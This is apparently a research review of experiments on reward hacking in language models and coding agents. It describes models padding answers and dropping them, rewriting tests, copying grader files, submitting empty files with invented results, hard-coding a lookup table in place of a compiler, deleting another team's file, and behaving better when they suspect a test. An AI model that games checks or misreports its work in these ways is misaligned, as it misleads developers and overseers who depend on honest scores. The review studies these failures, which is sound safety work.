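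The token limit mattered because the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens. At these settings, an average trained output of 193 words gains only about 0.4 from its length, so most of the reward probably came from citations and legal terms. The part of the reward with the smallest weight therefore seems to have caused most of the damage.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under this proxy. But an equally long and ornate essay that ends in an answer scores the same, so without the length limit the reward would not favour dropping the answer. They can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or simply reached the limit. A test with a higher limit would settle this. A short honest answer, such as a bare "Answer: Yes", scores about −1.1, roughly two points below the average output late in training, so a bonus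 for correctness would have to exceed two points to make it competitive.

The true reward looked flat because it subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, and both shares fell. Before training, 50 per cent of the held-out answers were right and 40 per cent were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2 per cent were right and 3.7 per cent were wrong, for an average of about 0.035. The share of right answers therefore fell by 43 percentage points, while the true reward fell by less than 0.07. It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set this accuracy fell.

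Sahoo and Shenk propose two diagnostics for this kind of failure. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of outputs, which ended at −0.02. The other, the regret gap, is the rise in proxy reward that no rise in true reward matches:

$$\text{RG}_t = \left(\hat R_t - \hat R_0\right) - \alpha\left(R_t - R_0\right).$$

Here $\hat R_t$ and $R_t$ are smoothed averages at step $t$, and $\alpha$ converts true reward into proxy units. The regret gap ended at about 1.1.

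Neither the correlation nor the regret gap would have given good warning of hacking. The correlation stayed near zero throughout the run, as it would for a model that guesses at random, so it can't be used to tell when hacking began. The regret gap estimates $\alpha$ from the first tenth of training, about 48 steps, on the assumption that proxy and true reward still move together then. But on the smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50.0 per cent at step 15 to 33.3 per cent at step 45. Both diagnostics also need correct answers to compare with. A third score, which measured how lawyerly the text looked, didn't need them, but it mostly tracked length and ended near its maximum.

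### Process rewards and solutions with no mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as the result, which should make bluffing harder. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two such reward models to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. They trained it on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and measured true quality as the share of problems solved.

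The scorer Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its estimate at the solution's last step served as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent.

The other scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, identifies the first mistake, so the reward was the lowest score given to any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake because it contains no mathematics. Once every output is the same, GRPO has no signal to undo the collapse.

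To estimate how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. On average, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246, the trained model's 0.641 and the reworded ones 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. This drop is probably not a side effect of rewording itself, because rewording ordinary solutions in a separate test on a larger Skywork scorer lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average. Accuracy hardly moved, so the other 57 per cent of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning. It includes anything that survives a change of wording, such as more elaborate wrong steps.

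The Qwen scorer had looked safer of the two in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on new problems. No string they found raised the Qwen scorer's average.

GRPO still raised the Qwen scorer's reward to its maximum almost immediately, probably because it could change more of the solution than the string search could. The string search could only add text, so the wrong step remained, and the worst step determines the score. GRPO could remove the steps altogether. A scorer that withstands a restricted attack may therefore fail under a less restricted one.

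The accuracy curves are flat partly because of the choice of task. A model of this size solves almost no AIME problems, so accuracy could hardly fall, and correct solutions were too rare to contribute much to training.

### A reward for formatting alone

Accuracy can fall further on easier problems because the model starts out getting more of them right. One small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and rewarded it only for putting its answer inside the requested tags. Accuracy was the share of outputs whose last number was correct, so it didn't depend on the tags.

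| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.438 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

Accuracy fell by nearly three quarters in the first 20 steps. A companion run that rewarded any output containing the correct number raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335, so the model was capable of improving. However, format compliance in that run fell from 0.390 to 0.062.

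The collapse in accuracy is a little surprising, because the reward ignored accuracy. If format and accuracy were unrelated among the model's outputs, their covariance would be zero and exponential tilting would not change accuracy. Either the well-formatted outputs were less often correct, perhaps because they left out the intermediate steps, or the updates damaged the model's arithmetic. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, and each run used a single random seed.

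In a third run, whose reward checked only the last number, accuracy rose or fell depending on how it was measured. It rose from 0.265 to 0.325 when the model sampled its tokens at random, as it does during training. When the model always chose the most likely next token, accuracy on 50 test questions fell from 0.460 to 0.320, a difference of seven answers.

### A search agent that searched too little

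These rewards left out correctness or used a task that was far too hard. The search agent in Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, was an ordinary attempt to build something useful. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward added up five parts:

- a score for overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
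- a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for malformed search requests.

Verma measured true quality as exact-match accuracy on held-out questions, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. At step 500 the reward was rising and accuracy averaged 26.8 per cent. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training broke down at step 1,302, when outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training broke down again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit wasn't the root cause.

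According to Verma, the agent collected points for looking diligent, partly by searching a lot. The training record fits a different hack better. At step 1,000 the agent made only about one search per question, and its score for grounded answers was about 88 per cent. Searching once and copying an answer from the results avoids most of the penalties and earns the bonus. This strategy fails on questions that need facts from two pages, which make up several of the test datasets.

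The size of the fall is uncertain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If the two averages come from six datasets of that size, a fall of 6.9 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. Two later evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. That difference of 7.7 points is larger than the fall itself, and Verma has not worked out what caused it. The case is still reasonable evidence that the reward had stopped tracking accuracy.

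### Dating the start of hacking

An AI judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a model is exploiting or when the exploitation started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 points if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part structure. They used the first judge's score without the bonus, called the clean score, as the measure of true quality.

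Six of the eight runs produced hacking, in which the proxy kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were the instruction-following run with blessing phrases and the medical run with the three-part structure. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time.

To find when hacking began, they tracked the average difference between the proxy and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring outputs in which fixed text-matching rules found the feature. They averaged each signal over five steps and looked for the first step at which both passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the full range of results as its uncertainty.

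The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any run showed hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The last three columns give each model's score on a separate benchmark for its task.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Untrained | Trained without bonus | Trained with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
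| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Within each set of prompts, features with a higher odds ratio spread earlier. This makes sense because training on the real task also reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers. A feature that mostly appears in bad answers has to overcome that pressure before it can spread.

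Most hacks spread quickly after the onset. The three-part structure spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 per cent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the structure spread.

The onset dates mark when the hack spread. True quality may have peaked earlier or later, because both signals measure how common the feature is and neither measures whether the clean score has stopped rising. The first signal equals 0.5 times the share of outputs that earn the bonus, so it reaches its thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 when 16 to 24 per cent of outputs have the feature.

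The two self-praise runs also started hacking last and did the most harm. Self-praise was correlated with failure from the beginning, so rewarding it also favoured worse answers, whereas an answer with a blessing phrase can still be good. Six runs are too few to be sure of this pattern. The other two medical runs finished slightly above the untrained model but below the model trained without a bonus. A developer who compared them only with the untrained model would see a small improvement and miss the performance lost to the hack.

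### How earlier fine-tuning plants the hack

A hack may originate outside reinforcement learning. To trace where hacks originate, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files. One contains some numbers, a target and an empty slot for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. The other contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The proxy reward is for passing the returned test. The true reward, which training never uses, is for solving the original puzzle. Wong, Engels and Nanda used a similar loophole on LeetCode-style problems, where the model could overwrite the tests.

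They trained eight Qwen and Llama models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters for five passes through about 4,000 puzzles. When the models had no earlier fine-tuning, six got better at the puzzle and two, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to hack. By the end, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60 per cent of the time, always by changing the target. In one puzzle it failed to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175 and gave a sum that came to 175.

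Next, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before starting reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, which left 15,599. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 per cent, were hacks that o4-mini produced without being told to. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. But the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had stayed honest without fine-tuning, later peaked at 80 to 90 per cent.

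A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes it fairly clear that examples of hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the later hacking. With those examples removed, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78. The examples also influenced the type of hack, since the model trained on them almost always rewrote the test.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated data and never learned to hack, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20 per cent of the time. To test whether more contamination would change this, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80 per cent of the time at every level, and it got there sooner when the share of hacks was higher. The 5 per cent set contains 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, so the share of hacks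 seems to matter more than their number. The comparison isn't perfect, because the smaller set also meant less fine-tuning on honest solutions.

True reward levelled off in the two models that discovered hacking by themselves, but fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after the contaminated fine-tuning. This may be because changing the target still requires a valid sum, so the model keeps practising arithmetic, while rewriting the test requires no arithmetic.

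### When hacking barely appears

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce reward hacking and mostly failed. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker measures true quality. The problem descriptions contain hints about the checker's flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

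The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the proxy reward, so most of the gain in proxy reward was real. The difference overstates hacking, because some of it came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed checkers missed.

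EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) were about equally able to find them, at about 35 per cent each. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

EleutherAI's result is consistent with the Countdown-Code results, in which Qwen3-8B also stayed honest until it was given examples of hacking. It is evidence against the idea that any model trained against a flawed checker will soon exploit it. However, EleutherAI could do only limited training runs, and the results don't rule out hacking taking over later in training.

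### Why some models find the hack

Much of the difference probably comes from how often the starting model already produces the hack. GRPO can reinforce only the outputs it samples. With groups of eight, a hack that makes up 1.2 per cent of outputs appears in about one group in eleven, and one that makes up 0.01 per cent in about one in 1,250. A hack gets its largest advantage on hard problems, so one that appears there regularly can spread quickly.

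The fastest failures fit this account. In the format-only run, 44 per cent of outputs already had the rewarded format before training. In the legal experiment, outputs varied in length from the start, so training favoured longer outputs in nearly every group. EleutherAI's models, by contrast, had to work out an exploit from a disguised hint before training could reinforce it.

It also matters whether one trick works on every problem. Rewriting the test passes every Countdown puzzle, and a single empty sentence passed the Qwen scorer on every AIME problem. Each of EleutherAI's 26 exploits needs its own trick, so finding one helps with the others only if the model learns a general tendency to hack. The fine-tuning results suggest that Qwen 3 learns this tendency much less readily than GPT-OSS.

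Starting frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B kept producing honest outputs after the same fine-tuning that led other models to hack. These experiments also didn't measure starting frequencies comparably. A direct test would vary the frequency of one hack in one model and keep everything else fixed. The contamination experiment comes closest, but it varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data, which may differ from the share in the model's own outputs.

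### Flat curves, falling curves and planted flaws

True quality tends to stay flat when the hack replaces work that would have failed anyway. The AIME runs are the extreme case, since the model could solve almost none of the problems. The two models that learned on their own to hack Countdown puzzles may be a milder case, if they changed the target mainly when they couldn't reach it. The curve in the legal experiment is flat because of its scoring instead.

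Quality falls when the hack displaces work that the model could do. In the legal model's outputs, extra length displaced the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave up on puzzles it could have learned to solve. The model rewarded only for format lost most of an ability that the reward didn't measure. The search agent's reward included a correctness term, but accuracy probably still fell, so adding such a term doesn't guarantee protection.

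Most of these rewards were deliberately weak. The legal and format-only rewards had no correctness term, and the rubric experiments gave a fixed bonus for a feature chosen in advance. These experiments can show how a hack spreads once it earns reward and how it affects the work, but not how often hacking arises in ordinary training, because the experimenters built in an exploitable flaw. Real judges have many weaker biases that can overlap, and a developer who notices one can change the reward during training.

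The Countdown-Code loophole is more realistic, since coding agents can often edit their own tests, and the hacks in its fine-tuning data arose without any prompting. The process reward models were real scorers with no added flaw, but the model trained against them was far too weak for the task. The search agent experiment came closest to ordinary training, but its accuracy figures are among the least certain. Most of the reinforcement learning runs used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might find subtler hacks sooner, or they might solve enough problems honestly to gain less from hacking.

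## Tests of finished models and coding agents

Developers can apply optimisation pressure to a finished model without changing its weights. They select on a proxy when they run the model many times and keep the highest-scoring result, let an agent retry until its tests pass, or rewrite a prompt until a judge approves the output. Like training, these methods can select high-scoring outputs that work badly.

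### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, then revises its program for a fixed number of steps. Each visible test checks a single feature. The agent never sees the hidden tests, which combine these features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

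For a program $c$, the reward hacking gap is the difference in pass rates:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c).$$

This is the score–quality gap, with hidden tests used to estimate true quality. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score on both is possible.

In most settings, the agents got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so under three different search strategies when running Claude Opus 4.6, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower each time.

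Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between features multiply faster than the tests do. The benchmark's figures fit this, since short tasks average 53 visible tests and long ones 54, while the code per test rises from about 100 lines to more than 800. But programming language may also be a factor, because seven of the nine shortest tasks use Python and all the longest ones use C or Go.

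### What more search does

Each run had two layers. An inner agent wrote the code, and an outer loop decided which version to develop further. Zhao and colleagues compared three outer loops:

- Linear improves one program step by step and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but returns the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions and keeps extending the most promising one.

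More search steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero throughout. It rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and was flatter under Autoresearch. The worst runs stayed bad and often got worse. No search strategy was safest for every agent. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch, while the open-source OpenCode had its largest under AIDE.

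In one AIDE run, where the task was to write a C compiler, the search discarded honest work. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed about half of the visible tests. Later it ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up its input in the table and printed the stored answer. AIDE chose this version because it scored higher, much as best-of-n would.

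The table below also includes a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built separately under human supervision. The compiler was never optimised against SpecBench.

| C compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Codex, lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Claude, supervised project | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

On the visible tests, Codex's honest program scores 53 per cent and its hacked program, the table, scores 97 per cent. The honest–hacked margin is therefore −44 points, although the honest program does 43 points better on the hidden tests. The supervised compiler scores 97.8 per cent on the visible tests, which is probably the same result as the table's, 45 passes out of 46. The visible score thus heavily favours the hack while the honest program is unfinished, and barely distinguishes the two once the honest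 program works.

Zhao and colleagues found a clearer effect of search in an earlier study, which they include as an appendix. Agents optimised 43 small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program in isolation, and the measure of true quality was the speed of training a whole model that used the program. The difference between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100.

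The study counts any gain on the proxy that doesn't speed up training as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a program takes up 2 per cent of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only 1 per cent, and measurement noise could hide that. Some of these "hacks" are probably real improvements to programs that have little effect on training speed.

### Does the gap measure hacking or lack of skill?

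In SpecBench, weaker models scored about as high as stronger models on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden tests, so their gaps were larger. One could object that the gap measures how hard it is to build a large system and has little to do with gaming the tests.

The supervised compiler supports the objection. It was never tuned to the visible tests, so its gap of 14.5 points can't come from exploiting them. Almost all of the gap comes from invalid programs that the compiler accepts but should reject. Of the task's 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests concentrate on language features such as pointers and loops. An honest agent could easily miss this requirement.

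Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues inspected were not deliberate either, and they classify exploits such as the lookup table as rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. Under the definitions used here, that database is an honest output of poor quality.

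Ordinary bugs can't explain the larger gaps, however. Suppose each feature works 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a hidden test combines three features. The hidden pass rate would be $0.97^3$, or about 91 per cent, which is 6 points below the rate for single features. A gap of 45 points would require hidden tests that each combine more than twenty features. The agents' features worked separately but failed when combined, and the visible tests don't penalise that kind of flaw.

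Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set to see whether the agents lacked ability or only feedback. The database task's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so at least some of the problem there was missing feedback. That task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so a change of this size amounts to three tests. The compiler task's gap grew by 25 points, which suggests a lack of ability. Several other tasks hardly changed.

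The objection therefore limits what we can infer from the gap about the model's intent, but the gap still shows how far a test score overstates the work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

Bad code can have a small gap. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all, and these had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests.

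### Finding individual hacks

Hidden tests look less useful for deciding whether a particular output is a hack. EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, adapts short programming problems so that agents can tamper with the tests. On this benchmark, AI judges that read the agents' work detected hacks better than hidden tests did, and the hidden tests added little.

This doesn't contradict SpecBench, because the two benchmarks measure different things. An edited test file or a list of hard-coded answers is easy to recognise in a short program, whereas a failed hidden test may only indicate a bug. A judge looking for cheating would find none in the database with the disconnected features, but the hidden tests would still show a gap of 65 points. The lookup-table compiler would fail both the judge's check and the hidden tests.

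Judges also miss some hacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviews agents' reasoning and actions with an automated monitor and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids judges by planting a detectable hack in each task, so that software can record when an agent uses it. This method reliably detects use of the planted hack but can't count hacks nobody anticipated.

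Auditing can also measure how much cheating inflates a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. In the baseline condition, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. The difference of 15.4 percentage points comes from cheating alone, whereas SpecBench's gap does not isolate the effect of cheating.

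Instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate, from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some runs by cheating, and a larger share of the remaining attempts probed the test system rather than searching the web. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but this could be chance, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

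### Revising a prompt to please a judge

People can also do the searching themselves. In Wahi's production case, a team copied an AI judge's favoured vocabulary into the prompt of a defect-finding model. The judge's pass rate for the model's reasons more than tripled, but precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change. A light edit to the prompt was enough because the model could use the favoured words whether or not its findings were correct.

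Clearer reasons might be valuable to readers in themselves, and precision is an incomplete measure of quality because it leaves out defects the model failed to report. Even so, a team that watched only the judge would have concluded that the model was much better at its job.

### How often models hack now

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often models take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. The tasks involve several steps, such as searching logs or training a small model, and the prompt contains no mention of cheating or oversight. Software records every command and file access, then classifies exploits into six types, including tampering with the scorer and skipping required steps.

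In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls when done as intended. OpenAI's o3 used two tool calls to find a file meant for the grader and copy the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

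Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The developers fine-tuned V3 mainly on example answers, whereas they trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The comparison makes reinforcement learning a plausible cause of the difference but, as Thaman acknowledges, doesn't isolate it, because anything else in the later stages of training could also differ. The counts are also small. Each model faced 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, or 180 tasks if each task in a chain is counted. The two rates would be consistent with 1 and 25 exploits out of 180.

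Making the environment harder to exploit, for instance by putting the grader's files out of the agent's reach, cut the exploit rate by 87.7 per cent, from about 6.5 to about 0.8 per cent, and the models completed just as many tasks as before. On harder versions of the tasks, even models with exploit rates near zero exploited more. Thaman interprets this to mean that safety training suppresses hacking only while the honest solution remains manageable. The lookup-table compiler fits this interpretation, since it replaced an honest program that had stalled at 53 per cent.

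More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table's rates for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

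| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. The range is wide enough that the broad ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, but five repeats of each test variant are probably too few to distinguish 0.8 from 1.1 per cent.

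Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a score, to include crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Deleting the file was harmful, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw in a reward.

### Do stronger models hack more?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. The software company Cursor reported that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, whose tests no honest program can pass, showed the same trend except among Claude models. On SpecBench, more capable models generally hacked less.

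The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. In SpecBench, skill narrows the gap because a better programmer builds features that work together. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass, so skill can help only in finding an exploit. A stronger model may therefore do better on SpecBench and worse on ImpossibleBench than a weaker one, even if both are equally willing to cheat.

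How often a model cheats also depends on its opportunities to do so. Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites the evaluation group METR, which found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had run on the same software tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's newer models had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have made real progress, but the tests are too different to measure how much.

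An agent's surroundings can change how often it cheats, even when the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, an effect that tests of single agents would miss.

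### When the model knows it is a test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) checked this with a honeypot, an environment containing a deliberately tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

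This was a quick experiment in one environment, chosen because the models were known to cheat there, and peralice calls the results tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user cared about, but such hints don't always help. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reprints, the hacking rate was 80 per cent both with and without a request not to cheat, and rose to 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended.

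Other results from peralice suggest that Fable 5.2's honesty is uneven. Across a larger set of honeypots, it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. The two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker, however, and Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer. It may have become better at spotting obvious traps without becoming much less willing to exploit a weak test.

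Anthropic's own audit gives some support to the idea that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the audit, which examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, another recent model. The audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report contains little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

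In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers change what the model believes about the grader.

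One test uses two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on invented documents. The first copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies must then choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task. Fine-tuning has an advantage over stating the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and give the answer it expects the evaluator to want.

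They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Saved version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it was honest 91 per cent of the time, so it would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary test with a grader that rewarded honesty. The results show that good behaviour can depend on a belief about the reward, but the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released or any current model, because these were intermediate versions without safety training.

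### Why a low hack rate says little about the reward

The hack rate is how often a model produces hacks, and the honest–hacked margin is the difference in reward between honest and hacked outputs. A model can have a low hack rate even when the reward strongly favours hacking, because it doesn't find the exploit, was trained elsewhere to avoid it, or suspects it is being tested. The first two reasons can also apply to a model that doesn't consider the reward while it works.

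The difference matters once someone applies more pressure. Suppose a model hacks in 0.8 per cent of its runs, the rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that a successful hack scores higher than any honest attempt. A developer who draws 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a hack with probability $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or about 55 per cent, even though the model's hack rate per run is still 0.8 per cent. A real task may offer more or fewer exploits than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the calculation illustrates the effect of selection and doesn't predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would behave.

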